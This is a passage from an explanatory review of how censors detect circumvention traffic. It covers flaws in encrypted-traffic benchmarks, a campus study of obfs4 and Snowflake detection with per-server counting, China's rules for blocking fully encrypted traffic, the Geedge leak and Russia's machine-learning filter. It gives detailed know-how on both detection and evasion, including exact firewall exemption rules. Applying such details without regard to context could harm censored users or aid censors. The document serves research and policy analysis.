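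A censor can also reduce false positives by combining evidence from several flows to the same server. At λ = 1,000, about 9% of the flows flagged by the hypothetical classifier with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate are proxy traffic. Suppose proxies are equally rare among servers, and the censor blocks a server only after flagging two separate flows to it. If the errors are independent, recall falls to 98% and the false-positive rate to 0.01%, and about 91% of the blocked servers are proxies. Real errors are not independent, because a server that runs an unusual but innocent program will be flagged repeatedly, so the true gain is smaller. Domain fronting prevents this kind of pooling because the proxy shares its addresses with a popular site, but the cloud companies have stopped allowing domain fronting.

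Finally, a censor can accept the damage. In February 2012, around the anniversary of its revolution, Iran blocked encrypted web connections on a large scale, although Dixon and colleagues think almost none of that traffic was related to circumvention. Fifield answers that such measures are temporary, and that even a censor that can tolerate the damage cannot do so for long. His point is fair for shutdowns, but China's block on Google was not a brief emergency measure.

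Fifield also concedes that censors make irrational decisions, and that when one blocks a supposedly safe tool, the designers may have overestimated the collateral damage. This makes the theory hard to refute, because any block can count as evidence that the damage was smaller than they thought. A proper test would need an estimate of the censor's tolerance made before the block. Dixon and colleagues wrote in 2016 that researchers had no way to say what false-positive rate a given censor would refuse to accept, and a year later Fifield still listed putting a dollar figure on the censor's costs as future work.

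## Whether high test scores survive on a real network

How well rarity protects an evader depends on the false-positive rate of the censor's classifier. Published scores are often close to perfect, and people who expect detection to win take them as a sign of what a censor could do. People who trust in rarity reply that the scores come from laboratories. Since 2024, researchers have re-examined the recorded traffic behind the scores and run a large test on a live university network. They found that single connections are much harder to classify than the scores suggest, but that a censor can recover most of the lost precision by classifying servers instead of connections.

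### What a benchmark score measures

Researchers usually test classifiers on benchmarks, public collections of recorded traffic in which each connection has a label such as "VPN" or the name of an app. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) retested a family of models based on the designs of language and image models. The papers that introduced these models reported up to 98% accuracy on encrypted traffic. Zhao and colleagues also built their own model, Pcap-Encoder, which distinguished VPN packets from other packets with 99.9% accuracy.

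Such a score is less useful to a censor than it seems. If a classifier scored as well on whole flows, with its errors spread evenly over the two classes, about half of the flows it flagged would still be false positives at λ = 1,000.

The recordings are another problem. The VPN score comes from ISCXVPN2016, a collection that members of a research laboratory recorded while using ordinary apps with and without a VPN. *SoK: Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 98.9% of its sessions are unencrypted, as are 89.3% of the sessions in a similar collection for Tor. By contrast, more than 93% of the pages loaded in Google's Chrome browser in October 2024 used encryption.

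The count of unencrypted traffic may be too high. The method detects only TLS and two related protocols, so it may treat other encrypted protocols, including those specific to some VPNs, as unencrypted. It also counts a brief address lookup the same as an hour of video. Still, Wickramasinghe and colleagues concluded that most of the "encrypted traffic" classifiers they surveyed had mistakenly used unencrypted traffic, because researchers kept reusing the same old datasets.

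### Shortcuts in the recordings

A model can also score well by learning a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right label in the recorded traffic but not outside it. Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran 348 experiments on two prominent models, ET-BERT, which treats packets like text, and YaTC, which treats them like images. The task was to recognise ten websites from modern encrypted traffic, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. With the data prepared as the models' designers had proposed, ET-BERT reached 91% and YaTC 93%. The researchers then randomised the fields that identify a particular device, server or session, such as addresses, port numbers and packet counters, and retrained the models. ET-BERT fell to 59% and YaTC to 68%.

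The designers of both models had suggested that they could find patterns in the encrypted content. When Wickramasinghe and colleagues gave the models only encrypted bytes, ET-BERT was right 12% of the time and YaTC 30%. They then replaced every encrypted byte with one fixed value, which left only the length of each message to learn from. ET-BERT still scored 12% and YaTC improved to 39%, so the encrypted bytes had not helped either model.

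Packet counters gave models an especially effective shortcut. Connections that use TCP, the protocol that carries most web pages, number their data so that the receiver can put it in order. The numbering starts at a random point for each connection and then climbs, so packets from the same connection have similar numbers, which packets from different connections rarely share. Earlier studies that classified single packets had shuffled them before splitting them into training and test sets. Packets from the same connection ended up in both sets, so a model could classify a test packet correctly by matching its number to a similar one in the training set.

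Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on recorded visits to 120 websites. When they shuffled packets between the training and test sets, ET-BERT named the right site 97.4% of the time. When they kept all the packets of a flow in the same set, its accuracy was 28.0%. Randomising only the counters and timestamps of the test packets in the shuffled version reduced accuracy to 19.5%, which confirms that the model had been relying on those fields.

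ET-BERT's designers first trained it on a large body of unlabelled traffic to teach it the general structure of network data. Zhao and colleagues skipped that step, started the model from random settings, and still got 97.1% on the shuffled packets. The training on unlabelled traffic therefore contributed almost nothing to the high score.

A single packet is very hard to classify, though, because it has no sequence of sizes to learn from. On whole flows, with no flow split between the training and test sets, the five published models recognised the website between 55% and 91% of the time. Encrypted flows do reveal a good deal about the website, but the published scores exaggerated how much.

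Even when each flow is kept whole, the same server can appear in both the training and test sets. Zhao and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the packets' address and control fields. Its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, was 78 out of 100 on the 120 websites, but only 39 without network addresses. Addresses help a censor recognise sites it already knows, but they don't help it find an unlisted proxy, because the proxy's address is what the censor is trying to discover.

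Duplicates also inflate scores. *When Simple Model Just Works* (Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 collections and found that removing repeated flows would shrink half of them to less than half their size. Copies of the same flow often ended up in both the training set and the test set. The researchers therefore tried a simple method that gives each test flow the label of the training flow whose first packets are most similar in size, timing and direction. It beat the best published result on two of the collections and came within one percentage point on several others. In a conference poster, Pesek, Luxemburk and Hynek (2025) reported that a version of this method using only ten packets matched or beat recent neural networks on eight benchmarks, even with a tenth of the training data.

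Some of this repetition is realistic, since programs send the same requests over and over and a censor would see many near-identical flows too. But a test that consists largely of repeats gives little idea of how the classifier will treat unfamiliar protocols, which are a major source of false positives.

Later work has begun to correct for these problems. *ProtoTab* (2026) reports that removing identifying fields and leaks lowers the accuracy of representative models by more than 20 percentage points. In *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026), a model called LEXNet identified sites without seeing their names, with about 79% accuracy on the 120-website collection and about 86% on Wickramasinghe and colleagues' newer collection of modern traffic to 40 sites. These are respectable results, but the tests include only flows to the listed sites, while nearly all flows on a censor's network go elsewhere.

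### Two weeks of campus traffic

Wails and colleagues tested the detection of obfs4 and Snowflake under conditions closer to a censor's. For two weeks in March and April 2022, they received a copy of the packets crossing a university's Wi-Fi network and recorded 54,355,226 ordinary flows to about 600,000 destinations, counting each pair of address and port as one destination. To protect the people on campus, they saved only measurements such as packet sizes and randomness, not the contents, and scrambled the addresses with a key they later discarded.

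The researchers generated the circumvention traffic on eight machines that they connected to the same Wi-Fi network. Each machine opened popular websites through the Tor Browser, and the same equipment recorded its flows and everyone else's. Wang and colleagues had generated their disguised traffic separately from the ordinary traffic. This can introduce accidental differences, such as in delay, that a classifier may learn instead of the disguise.

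The researchers ran eight of their own obfs4 bridges in Google data centres and added seven more for their altered version of the protocol. They ended up with 83,002 obfs4 flows and about 5.9 million Snowflake flows.

The researchers put about 40% of the flows in the training set and the rest in the test set. No destination appeared in both, so a classifier could not succeed by recognising a server it had already seen. The classifiers also received no addresses or port numbers. Each learned from 1,500 ordinary flows and 1,500 circumvention flows, with the ordinary ones drawn from many different ports so that web traffic would not dominate. The test set contained 13.4 million ordinary TCP flows. All results are averages over ten runs.

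One possible shortcut remains, because the circumvention flows all came from automated page visits, each with a freshly started browser, while the ordinary flows came largely from people. A classifier might have learned some patterns of automated browsing along with the traits of obfs4, in which case it would miss more obfs4 flows from real users.

### The 2015 method on newer traffic

Wails and colleagues first repeated the decision-tree test that Wang and colleagues published in 2015. The tree that relied on packet randomness still caught 98% of obfs4 flows, but its false-positive rate was 6%, compared with 0.3% in the original study. That lowers its break-even point, where false positives equal correct detections, from about 330 other flows per obfs4 flow to 16.

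They suggest that the ordinary traffic on their network was more varied than the web traffic in the original test. This may not be the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues had also found a rate of about 0.3% on campus recordings. The spread of encryption between 2014 and 2022 could have contributed, because encrypted content looks random even when nobody is trying to disguise it.

Adding packet sizes to the randomness measures halved the false-positive rate to 3%. That is still far too high when circumvention is rare, because precision falls from 97% at λ = 1 to 0.98 / (0.98 + 30), or about 3%, at λ = 1,000.

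The average rate also hides large differences between kinds of traffic. Wails and colleagues grouped the ordinary flows by destination port, which roughly indicates the protocol in use. The randomness tree wrongly flagged 11% of flows to ports that had not appeared in the training set and 19% of flows to ports outside the thousand most common. For the second group, the break-even point is only about 5.

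This matters a great deal for obfs4, which hides among rare protocols. A censor can narrow its search to unfamiliar traffic, as Xue and colleagues did, but this classifier makes several times as many mistakes on that traffic. Wails and colleagues add that rare traffic can still be important, because an obscure port may serve a critical process that would be harmful to block.

### A neural network and its price

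The researchers then tried neural networks that others had designed to guess which websites Tor users were visiting. The best was a convolutional neural network, which looks for local patterns in a sequence. Its input was the sizes of a flow's packets in order, with a plus or minus sign marking each packet's direction, so nobody had to choose features by hand.

Packet sizes were a weak point of obfs4. The protocol sends data in bursts of nearly full-size packets, followed by one packet of random size. Its designers concentrated on making the bytes unrecognisable and paid less attention to the shape of the bursts.

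The network caught practically every obfs4 flow at a false-positive rate of 0.29%, about a tenth of the best decision tree's. At λ = 1,000, its precision was 1 / (1 + 0.0029 × 1,000), or 26%, compared with 3% for the tree. Nearly three out of four flagged flows would still be false positives.

The classifier performed very differently on Snowflake's two kinds of flow. The connection that carries the user's data to a volunteer's browser was the easiest target in the study, probably because it lasts much longer than most flows that use the same protocol, UDP. The false-positive rate was 0.0057%, so precision at λ = 1,000 was 1 / (1 + 0.057), or 95%. That false-positive rate is based on only about 30 mistakes among some 545,000 ordinary UDP flows in the test set.

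The request that a user sends to Snowflake's matchmaking server was the hardest traffic to detect. It is a genuine TLS connection to a large web service, and most TCP flows on the network are also TLS. The classifier wrongly flagged 18% of ordinary flows when looking for it.

The following table gives the results of Wails and colleagues, with the last column worked out from their rates by the precision formula.

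| Classifier and target | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at λ = 1 | Precision at λ = 1,000 | Precision at λ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (randomness), obfs4 | 98% | 6% | 95% | 2% | below 0.1% |
| Decision tree (randomness and sizes), obfs4 | 98% | 3% | 97% | 3% | below 0.1% |
| Neural network, obfs4 | 100% | 0.29% | above 99% | 26% | below 0.1% |
| Neural network, Snowflake data | 100% | 0.0057% | above 99% | 95% | 1.7% |
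| Neural network, Snowflake matchmaking | 98% | 18% | 85% | 1% | below 0.1% |

Wails and colleagues think real networks may well carry more than a million ordinary flows for every circumvention flow, a base rate at which none of the classifiers is of much use by itself.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. The best neural network classified about 3,500 flows per second on one graphics processor, a chip that runs neural networks quickly. The researchers compared this with a backbone link, a main line between large networks, on which a monitoring organisation had never reported more than 150,000 flows per second. Keeping up with that link would take at most 50 processors at about $5,000 each, or $250,000 in total. A national censor has many links to watch and would also have to record the packet sizes of every flow before classifying it. The researchers still consider the cost feasible for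 medium-sized and large censors, the biggest of which reportedly spend billions of dollars.

The mistakes would be harder to tolerate. At 150,000 flows per second, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.29% would wrongly flag about 435 ordinary flows every second on that one link.

### Judging servers instead of flows

A censor can do much better by classifying servers instead of individual flows. People who use obfs4 connect to the same bridge repeatedly, so circumvention flows are concentrated at a few destinations. Wails and colleagues kept the neural network but used its classifications of individual flows only as evidence about the server that received them.

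For each destination, the method stores the number of flows it has classified and the number it has flagged. The flagged share should settle near the true-positive rate, close to 100%, if the destination is an obfs4 bridge, and near the false-positive rate, close to zero, if it is an ordinary server. Once the method has seen enough flows, it classifies the destination as a bridge if the flagged share is above the midpoint between the two rates.

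How many flows are enough follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. Suppose the classifier's verdicts on a server's flows are independent of one another. After m flows, the chance that the flagged share is more than ε away from its expected value is at most 2e^(−2ε²m). The halfway point lies (TPR − FPR) / 2 away from each rate, so this distance is ε. To keep the chance of a mistake below a chosen value α, the censor needs 2e^(−2ε²m) ≤ α, which rearranges to m ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²). Substituting for ε gives the published bound:

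m ≥ ln(4/α²) / (TPR − FPR)²

Wails and colleagues set α, the chance of error, to one in a million. On the separate validation sample they had used to choose their classifier's settings, the network had a true-positive rate of 0.96 and a false-positive rate of 0.00051. The numerator is ln(4 × 10¹²), or about 29.02. The denominator is the squared difference between the two rates, 0.95949², or about 0.921. Dividing gives 31.5, so the censor has to see 32 flows to a server before it decides. For an error chance of one in a trillion, it would need only 62.

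The bound also changes what counts as a good classifier, because it depends on the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates and not on their ratio. On the full test set the network's false-positive rate was 0.29%, nearly six times as high as on the validation sample. That difference lowers precision from 65% to 26% for a censor that judges single flows at λ = 1,000, but it hardly matters to a censor that judges servers. With the test-set rates, the bound is 30 flows. A censor using a much weaker network, which caught 79% of its target with a false-positive rate of 0.32%, would need 47.

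The bound also doesn't depend on the base rate, meaning how rare bridges are, because α limits the chance of misjudging any one server. With 600,000 servers and a one-in-a-million chance of error for each, the censor should expect to block fewer than one ordinary server by mistake.

The experiment came close to this prediction. In a test set of 410,911 destinations, judging each one after a single flow would have mislabelled more than a thousand ordinary servers as obfs4 bridges. After 20 flows, that number fell to about one. With slightly more flows, the average number of mislabelled servers fell below one, and the method still identified all of the researchers' bridges. The method stores at most 14 bits per destination, and the researchers estimate that a censor could track four billion destinations with no more than 50 gigabytes of storage.

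In the slides for their conference talk, Wails and colleagues called flow-based classification "probably too noisy for censors to employ effectively" and described classifying servers as much easier. When the targeted traffic is rare, a classifier with a 0.29% false-positive rate is useless against single flows. But the same classifier is good enough to find a fixed server that many people use.

### Where the server method could fail

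The evidence for perfect recall is thin, because the researchers had only 15 bridges. A method that catches 82% of bridges would catch all 15 about one time in twenty. The bridges were also unusually busy. The eight obfs4 bridges received about 10,000 flows each in two weeks, because the automated visitors started a new browser for every page. The method makes no decision about a server until it reaches 32 flows, and a private bridge shared by a few friends might not reach that number for a long time. Wails and colleagues think a censor would accept this, since the method would still catch the most popular bridges.

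The independence assumption is more doubtful. When the classifier keeps making the same mistake about an innocent server, more flows only make the censor more confident in the wrong answer. The bound does not cover this case, because it assumes that every ordinary server is flagged at the same low rate.

The reported results give a slight hint of this problem. Wails and colleagues report that 2.4 in a million ordinary servers were mistaken for obfs4, or about one of the 410,911. Only around a tenth of those servers received enough flows for the method to judge them, so the rate among judged servers is closer to one in 40,000. That is far above the calculated rate of one in a million, although a single mistake is too few to measure a rate. Finding only one also suggests that persistent mistakes were rare on this campus. A national network carries traffic that a university's Wi-Fi does not,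 such as that of factories, banks and phone companies, and a censor could learn how often the classifier misjudges their servers only by trying it.

Finally, the method needs a server that keeps the same address and behaves consistently. It does not suit Snowflake's data connections, although they were the easiest flows to detect, because they lead to volunteers' browsers, which come and go and may each receive only a few connections. A censor could look for users instead, but their circumvention flows are mixed with their ordinary traffic. Wails and colleagues therefore recommend that developers replace permanent bridges with short-lived ones, or give different servers different protocols. CenShaper, by Hussain and colleagues, similarly gives every proxy its own disguise.

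## What censors are known to run

Wails and colleagues showed that a censor could find obfs4 bridges with a neural network and a running count for each server. The evidence on whether any censor does this is uneven. For China, researchers have sent chosen data through the Great Firewall and recorded what it blocked. They also have files leaked from one of the firewall's suppliers, which are better evidence of what the supplier's equipment can do than of where the state uses it. The evidence on Russia's new machine-learning filter is press reports about budgets and plans.

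### Testing the Great Firewall from outside

On November 6, 2021, people in China began reporting that their Shadowsocks and VMess servers had stopped working. Two days later, as the Communist Party's Central Committee opened a four-day meeting, a developer of the circumvention tool Outline reported a sudden drop in use from China. Since 2019, the firewall had detected Shadowsocks servers by inspecting traffic and then probing the servers to confirm. Wu and colleagues found that it was now blocking fully encrypted connections in real time based on the traffic alone, which nobody had observed on such a scale before.

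To work out how China's firewall detects fully encrypted traffic, the researchers rented eleven servers in Beijing data centres and four in San Francisco. The American servers accepted connections on every port and never replied. The researchers didn't need to run a circumvention tool, because a message of random bytes looks like fully encrypted traffic and set off the same block. After blocking a connection, the firewall dropped everything the client sent to the same server port for up to three minutes, so the researchers used five failed attempts to reconnect to confirm a block.

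One successful connection did not show that the firewall allowed a message, because the firewall blocked only about a quarter of the connections that qualified for blocking. The researchers therefore sent each message up to 25 times and counted it as allowed only if every connection succeeded. With a 26.3% chance of a block each time, a message that qualified for blocking would get through all 25 times about once in 2,000 tries.

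The researchers first sent messages made of a single byte value repeated 100 times. A byte has eight bits, each a one or a zero, so there were 256 such messages. The firewall blocked 40 of them, and in all 40 the repeated byte had exactly four ones. The researchers then alternated two values that had passed, one with seven ones and the other with a single one. The firewall blocked the mixture, which averages four ones per byte, so it was evidently averaging over the whole packet. They then sent 401 more messages, ranging from all zeros to all ones. The firewall blocked those that averaged between 3.4 and 4.6 ones per byte and allowed the rest.

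Of the 70 byte values with exactly four ones, only 40 had triggered a block. The other 30 were all printable characters, meaning the letters, digits and punctuation of plain English text. The researchers then designed messages that could qualify for only one possible exemption at a time, and varied them until the firewall's reaction changed.

### Blocking whatever looks like nothing else

The rules found in these tests describe ordinary traffic rather than circumvention traffic. The firewall examines the first data packet the client sends and blocks the connection unless the packet meets at least one of five conditions.

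| The firewall exempts a first packet if | Ordinary traffic that this spares |
|---|---|
| it averages at most 3.4 or at least 4.6 ones per byte | Protocols whose opening contains many zeros, such as address lookups sent over TCP |
| its first six bytes are printable | Remote logins (SSH), email delivery (SMTP) and file transfer (FTP) |
| more than half of its bytes are printable | Messages made up mostly of text |
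| it contains more than 20 printable bytes in a row | Messages with one long stretch of text |
| its first few bytes match TLS or HTTP | Web traffic |

The last condition is nearly redundant, because most web traffic would pass under one of the others. Wu and colleagues suspect that it saves computation, since web connections make up most traffic and comparing a few bytes is quicker than counting the 1 bits in a whole packet. They also tested Chinese text in two encodings and found that neither was exempt. They suggest that Chinese text may be too rare in first packets, or too hard to recognise, to be worth a rule.

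Tschantz and colleagues had found that real censors mostly avoided tests that block traffic for lacking some trait. Iran's 2020 policy, which allowed only three protocols, was a strict version of this approach. China's rules are much more permissive, since almost any structure in the first packet is enough to exempt a connection.

They also take very little computation. The firewall checked only the first data packet of a connection, and only when the connection ran from a client in China to a server abroad. It ignored UDP, the protocol that many video calls use, so people with a blocked Shadowsocks server could find that calls still worked while most websites did not. By comparison, the neural network that Wails and colleagues tested needs the size and direction of a series of packets from every flow.

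The rules work well for their narrow purpose. A random byte is printable 95 times in 256, so the chance that six in a row are printable is (95/256)⁶, or about 0.26%. The other exemptions hardly ever apply to a random packet of 200 bytes. The rules therefore catch more than 99% of such packets, about the same recall as the best academic classifiers achieve against obfs4.

Experiments like these firmly establish what the firewall does. The researchers controlled both ends of every connection, repeated their tests from machines at two hosting companies, and found all the rules still in force when they retested in February 2023. The experiments can't show how the rules came about. Someone could have written them by hand or chosen the thresholds by fitting a model to recorded traffic, though simple cutoffs, such as half the bytes or the first six, look more like a person's choices.

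### Where the rules apply

The firewall applies these rules to only some connections. In May 2022 the researchers scanned a tenth of all IPv4 addresses and sent random data from Beijing to about seven million that answered. They repeated the scan with harmless data to exclude servers that were refusing connections for reasons unrelated to the firewall. Of the 5.5 million addresses with a clear result, 98% were unaffected.

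The affected 2%, just over 109,000 addresses, belonged to a handful of companies. Among 538 networks with enough results to judge, only seven had more than 30% of their addresses affected. Within a network, the firewall tended to cover either all of a block of neighbouring addresses or none of it. The covered blocks belonged to popular firms that rent out servers on which anyone can set up a proxy, such as Alibaba's American branch, Constant and parts of DigitalOcean. The firewall did not cover large delivery networks such as Cloudflare and Akamai, which carry other companies' websites and don't usually rent servers to individuals.

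Even for the covered addresses, the firewall acted on only 26.3% of qualifying connections. Wu and colleagues suggest that this saves computing power and reduces the harm to ordinary traffic. Acting on a random quarter of connections cuts correct and mistaken blocks by the same factor, so it reduces the number of mistakes but leaves precision unchanged. Concentrating on rented servers does raise precision, because proxies are more common there than in traffic as a whole. This lowers λ in the precision formula without improving the censor's test.

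Ignoring three connections in four reduces the censor's recall only slightly in practice, because a person browsing through a proxy opens many connections to the same port of the same server. On average, the fourth or so triggers a block, which makes the port unreachable for up to three minutes. An ordinary program that connects once gets through three times in four. Each block applies only to one client and one port of one server. When the researchers triggered blocks on 500 ports at once, about 40% of the blocks lasted only ten seconds, which suggests that the firewall can maintain only a limited number at a time.

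The scan also bears on host-based detection, which judges a server by many flows together. Wu and colleagues found that the number of connections before a block followed the pattern expected if each connection had the same independent chance of triggering one. If the firewall had been adding up evidence against each server, later connections would have been more likely to trigger a block than earlier ones. The real-time system was therefore apparently not accumulating evidence, at least over the 25 or fewer connections in each test. Slower systems might do so over days or weeks, which a test this short could not detect.

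### What the rules would block on a campus

To estimate how many ordinary connections the rules would block, Wu and colleagues applied them to a copy of the traffic entering and leaving the University of Colorado Boulder. They blocked nothing and, for each connection the rules would have blocked, recorded only the port numbers and first six bytes. Between July and September 2022, the rules would have blocked 9.7 million of 1.7 billion TCP connections, or about 0.6%.

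Some of those connections could have been real circumvention traffic, but their first six bytes suggest that many were not. In fully encrypted traffic, all of the roughly 281 trillion possible six-byte openings are equally likely, so repeats should be very rare. On the campus, one opening appeared in 479,000 of the connections that the rules would have blocked, and another appeared in 427,000. These were probably the standard openings of two ordinary programs, though the researchers couldn't identify most of the protocols involved. Adding an exemption for the most common opening would remove 5% of the mistakes.

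If the rules catch practically all fully encrypted connections and 0.6% of the others, they block equal numbers of ordinary and circumvention flows when there are about 170 ordinary flows per circumvention flow. For the randomness test that Wang and colleagues published in 2015, this break-even ratio was about 390 on an older campus recording. The two campuses and periods differ too much for an exact comparison, but there is no sign that the deployed test is more accurate than the published one. China made its test usable, despite its mediocre accuracy, by restricting where it applied.

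The researchers also used the campus traffic to check their rules. The 9.7 million connections had 442,928 different six-byte openings. The researchers added random data to each opening and sent the result through the real firewall, to see whether it let through anything it should have blocked under their rules. It did so for only one opening, which led them to widen the exemption for TLS. This is strong evidence that they had missed no other exemption based on the first six bytes. It is weaker evidence about exemptions that depend on later bytes, because random data had replaced the original contents.

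The 0.6% figure describes traffic at an American university, but the firewall applies the rules to connections from China to foreign hosting companies, where the mix of programs is surely different. For covered addresses, the 26.3% sampling would reduce the share blocked to about 0.16%, not counting repeat connections that fail while a block lasts.

### Active probing

The real-time rules worked alongside active probing, the censor's older check. As early as August 2011, the firewall was sending apparently random data to foreign servers that had accepted remote logins from China. It later used probes to confirm suspected Tor bridges and, from May 2019, Shadowsocks servers. For Shadowsocks, it picked out suspicious connections by the length and randomness of the first data packet, then sent the server several kinds of probe in stages.

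The developers of Shadowsocks, Outline and V2Ray redesigned their servers so that probing them would reveal nothing useful. The firewall stopped blocking these servers in September 2020 and did not resume until new rules arrived in November 2021. Wu and colleagues think this success is part of the reason the censor turned to judging traffic without a probe to confirm the result. That method is less accurate, and its extra mistakes also affected people who had nothing to do with circumvention.

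The researchers also tested how the two systems are related. For three weeks in 2022 they sent 14 kinds of message from Beijing to two servers in San Francisco, only one of which had an address subject to the real-time blocking. Each port on the server not subject to blocking received about 170,000 connections. Only random messages of 200 bytes drew probes, 679 in total, or about four for every thousand connections. Random messages of 2 and 50 bytes drew none, and neither did messages that qualified for one of the five exemptions. The probing system therefore seems to use the same exemptions as the real-time system, with an additional rule about length.

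The firewall probed the uncovered server but never blocked its connections, so probing reaches servers that instant blocking does not. This makes sense for a censor worried about mistakes, because probing an innocent server does almost no harm, while instantly blocking it interrupts somebody's connection. In more than 99% of tests on the covered server, the firewall blocked the connection without probing first.

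The suspicion rules have also changed, apparently after 2020 and in a way that reduces false alarms. Wu and colleagues took 282 messages from an earlier study, all of which had attracted probes, and found that 45 would now be exempt because more than half their bytes were printable.

*Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (June 2026), a study of underground commercial circumvention services, still lists passive traffic analysis and active probing as the ways China's firewall detects circumvention. It cites earlier work for both and adds no new measurements of either.

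### The leaked files of a supplier

Experiments from outside can find only behaviour that somebody thinks to test for. Researchers gained inside evidence on September 11, 2025, when about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge Networks and MESA Lab appeared online. Geedge is a company founded in 2018, and MESA is a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that supplied much of Geedge's staff. Geedge's chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is often called the father of the Great Firewall. Mingshi Wu reports in *Geedge & MESA Leak* that the company serves regional governments in Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian and exports to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, among others.

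About 500 of the 600 gigabytes are a single archive of a server that stored software packages. The rest includes documents, work tickets and source code. InterSecLab, a research group, spent nine months indexing and translating the material with partners, but its work and the first press reports dealt with the documents. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) later analyzed the source code in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*. They rebuilt Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, from the leaked code and ran a copy, which let them examine which protocols it can interpret and how its operators write the rules that block sites, proxies and other resources.

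The published descriptions mostly cover fixed rules and lists. Tom's Hardware's *China's Great Firewall springs huge leak* reports that the code includes modules for identifying and slowing down particular circumvention tools. Much of the code is for detecting VPNs by deep packet inspection and for SSL fingerprinting, which recognises a program by the way it opens a TLS connection. DomainTools' *Inside the Great Firewall Part 2* (2025), a security company's reading of more than 7,000 of the files, reports that the gateway can also intercept TLS connections. A censor that can decrypt a connection doesn't need to guess its type from packet sizes, but interception normally works only on devices that accept the censor's certificate.

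Geedge also collects server addresses. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*, relying on InterSecLab, describes a shared database of VPN servers, proxies and bridges, compiled from Geedge's installations around the world. Once one country identifies a server, the others can block it almost immediately, without a classifier of their own. As with the server-level detection that Wails and colleagues recommended, the censor gains from every sighting of a fixed server. A sighting can come from a probe, a fingerprint or a person who signed up for the service.

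The leak is good evidence that a commercial censorship product depends heavily on rules, fingerprints and address lists. It is much weaker evidence about whether the product also uses trained models. A firewall rule can block all traffic labeled "VPN" whether a fingerprint or a neural network supplied the label, so the rule format doesn't show how the system labels traffic. Source code alone also can't show which features a given customer has switched on.

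Researchers have linked the product to only part of the Great Firewall. The rebuilt gateway uses its own random number generators and reads messages in peculiar ways. Ablove and colleagues used these quirks as fingerprints to recognise Geedge's product, and similar installations, in the Great Firewall. But Cimpanu (2026), in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*, reports that only one of the firewall's three known DNS injectors behaved like Geedge's code. DNS injectors answer lookups of forbidden site names with false addresses, which is a different task from classifying encrypted traffic, so the match does not establish that Geedge's code also applies the 2021 rules.

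The Great Firewall is a collection of systems from several suppliers, and it may differ between regions. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* treats Geedge's provincial contracts as a departure from the centralised censorship that observers had assumed. That limits how far the experiments by Wu and colleagues generalise, since all their machines in China were in Beijing. A user in Xinjiang might face the same rules plus another layer of censorship.

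The code also has ordinary engineering problems. In a passage that Cimpanu quotes, Ablove and colleagues call the gateway's complexity and flexibility "a double-edged sword", because they hinder circumvention but make the code harder to maintain and keep correct. Core parts are written in C, where memory errors are easy to make, and the developers copied code from several outside sources. In one incident, a database update caused a central component to restart. Academic papers usually assume that a censor's classifier runs exactly as designed on every packet, but the software from at least one major supplier does not.

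Other researchers are using the files to improve measurement. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues extracted 6,915,266 domain names from them (*Geedge Cases*, 2026). Such names can help show which websites a censor cares about, but they reveal little about how it recognises disguised traffic.

### Russia's machine-learning filter

In November 2026 Russia appeared to have deployed the kind of system that researchers had been studying. Roskomnadzor, the country's media regulator, had built a machine-learning filter for internet traffic at a cost of 2.27 billion rubles (about $27 million at the previous month's exchange rate), according to Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026), which relays a report by Forbes Russia. The filter supplements TSPU, Russia's existing filtering system, and runs a Russian-made model on the regulator's own infrastructure.

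The government has disclosed no further details, such as what the model takes as input, what traffic it was trained on, how often it is wrong, or whether it blocks connections itself or only flags them for other equipment. It isn't clear whether the model looks for VPNs. Filtering traffic could also mean recognising banned content, and in 2024 the newspaper Kommersant reported that Roskomnadzor wanted AI to help maintain its register of forbidden information.

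The 2.27 billion rubles could pay for a classifier of the academic kind, but also for many other things. Wails and colleagues estimate that the processors to run a neural network on one busy backbone link would cost at most $250,000, so the sum would equip about a hundred such links, leaving aside all other costs. Meduza's account rests on the regulator's programme document for 2026 to 2028, which is good evidence that the state assigned the money and planned the system, but poor evidence of how well the system works. To measure that, somebody would have to send known traffic through it from inside Russia, as Wu and colleagues did in China.

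A month earlier, Kommersant had reported a more ambitious plan in *Власти собирались выявлять VPN-сервисы с помощью ИИ* (2026; "The authorities planned to identify VPN services with AI"). Russia's digital ministry had proposed using AI to block VPNs with 95% effectiveness. A draft of the national AI plan to 2030 included this measure and a target for AI to analyse the traits of 70% of the VPN services that the state blocks. The ministry told the newspaper that the current version of the plan contains nothing of the kind. Kommersant's source said that agencies propose many measures for such plans and some are never implemented.

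The headline of TechRadar's *Russia's next tool to fight VPNs appears to be AI* also claimed that the numbers suggest the tool is "scarily effective", but they were draft targets that no system had achieved. The 95% target could mean a share of VPN services, connections or users, and a censor could block 95% of services by collecting their addresses without classifying any traffic. The reported target included no false-positive rate, so nobody could tell from it how much ordinary traffic the plan would have cut off.

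Kommersant's source added that the algorithms Russia already uses for "intelligent" traffic analysis are not AI. A month later, Meduza reported that the machine-learning system had been built and integrated. Both accounts could be true if the new system came into use in the meantime, or if officials call only some algorithms "AI".

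## How fast each side adapts

A classifier that works when a censor first deploys it may fail a few months later. Users notice at once when their connections stop working, and developers can then change the traffic. The record is patchy, but some changes and the responses to them have dates precise enough to compare.

| Move | Reply | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019: China starts finding Shadowsocks servers by traffic analysis and probing | September 2020: redesigned servers work in China | 16 months |
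| September 2020: redesigned servers work in China | November 6, 2021: China blocks them by traffic analysis alone | 14 months |
| November 6, 2021: China blocks by traffic analysis alone | January 14, 2022: three developers have added a fix | 69 days |
| January 14, 2022: three developers have added a fix | None by February 14, 2023 | Over 13 months |
| December 1, 2021: some Russian providers block Snowflake | December 8, 2021: a tester builds a version that works | 7 days |
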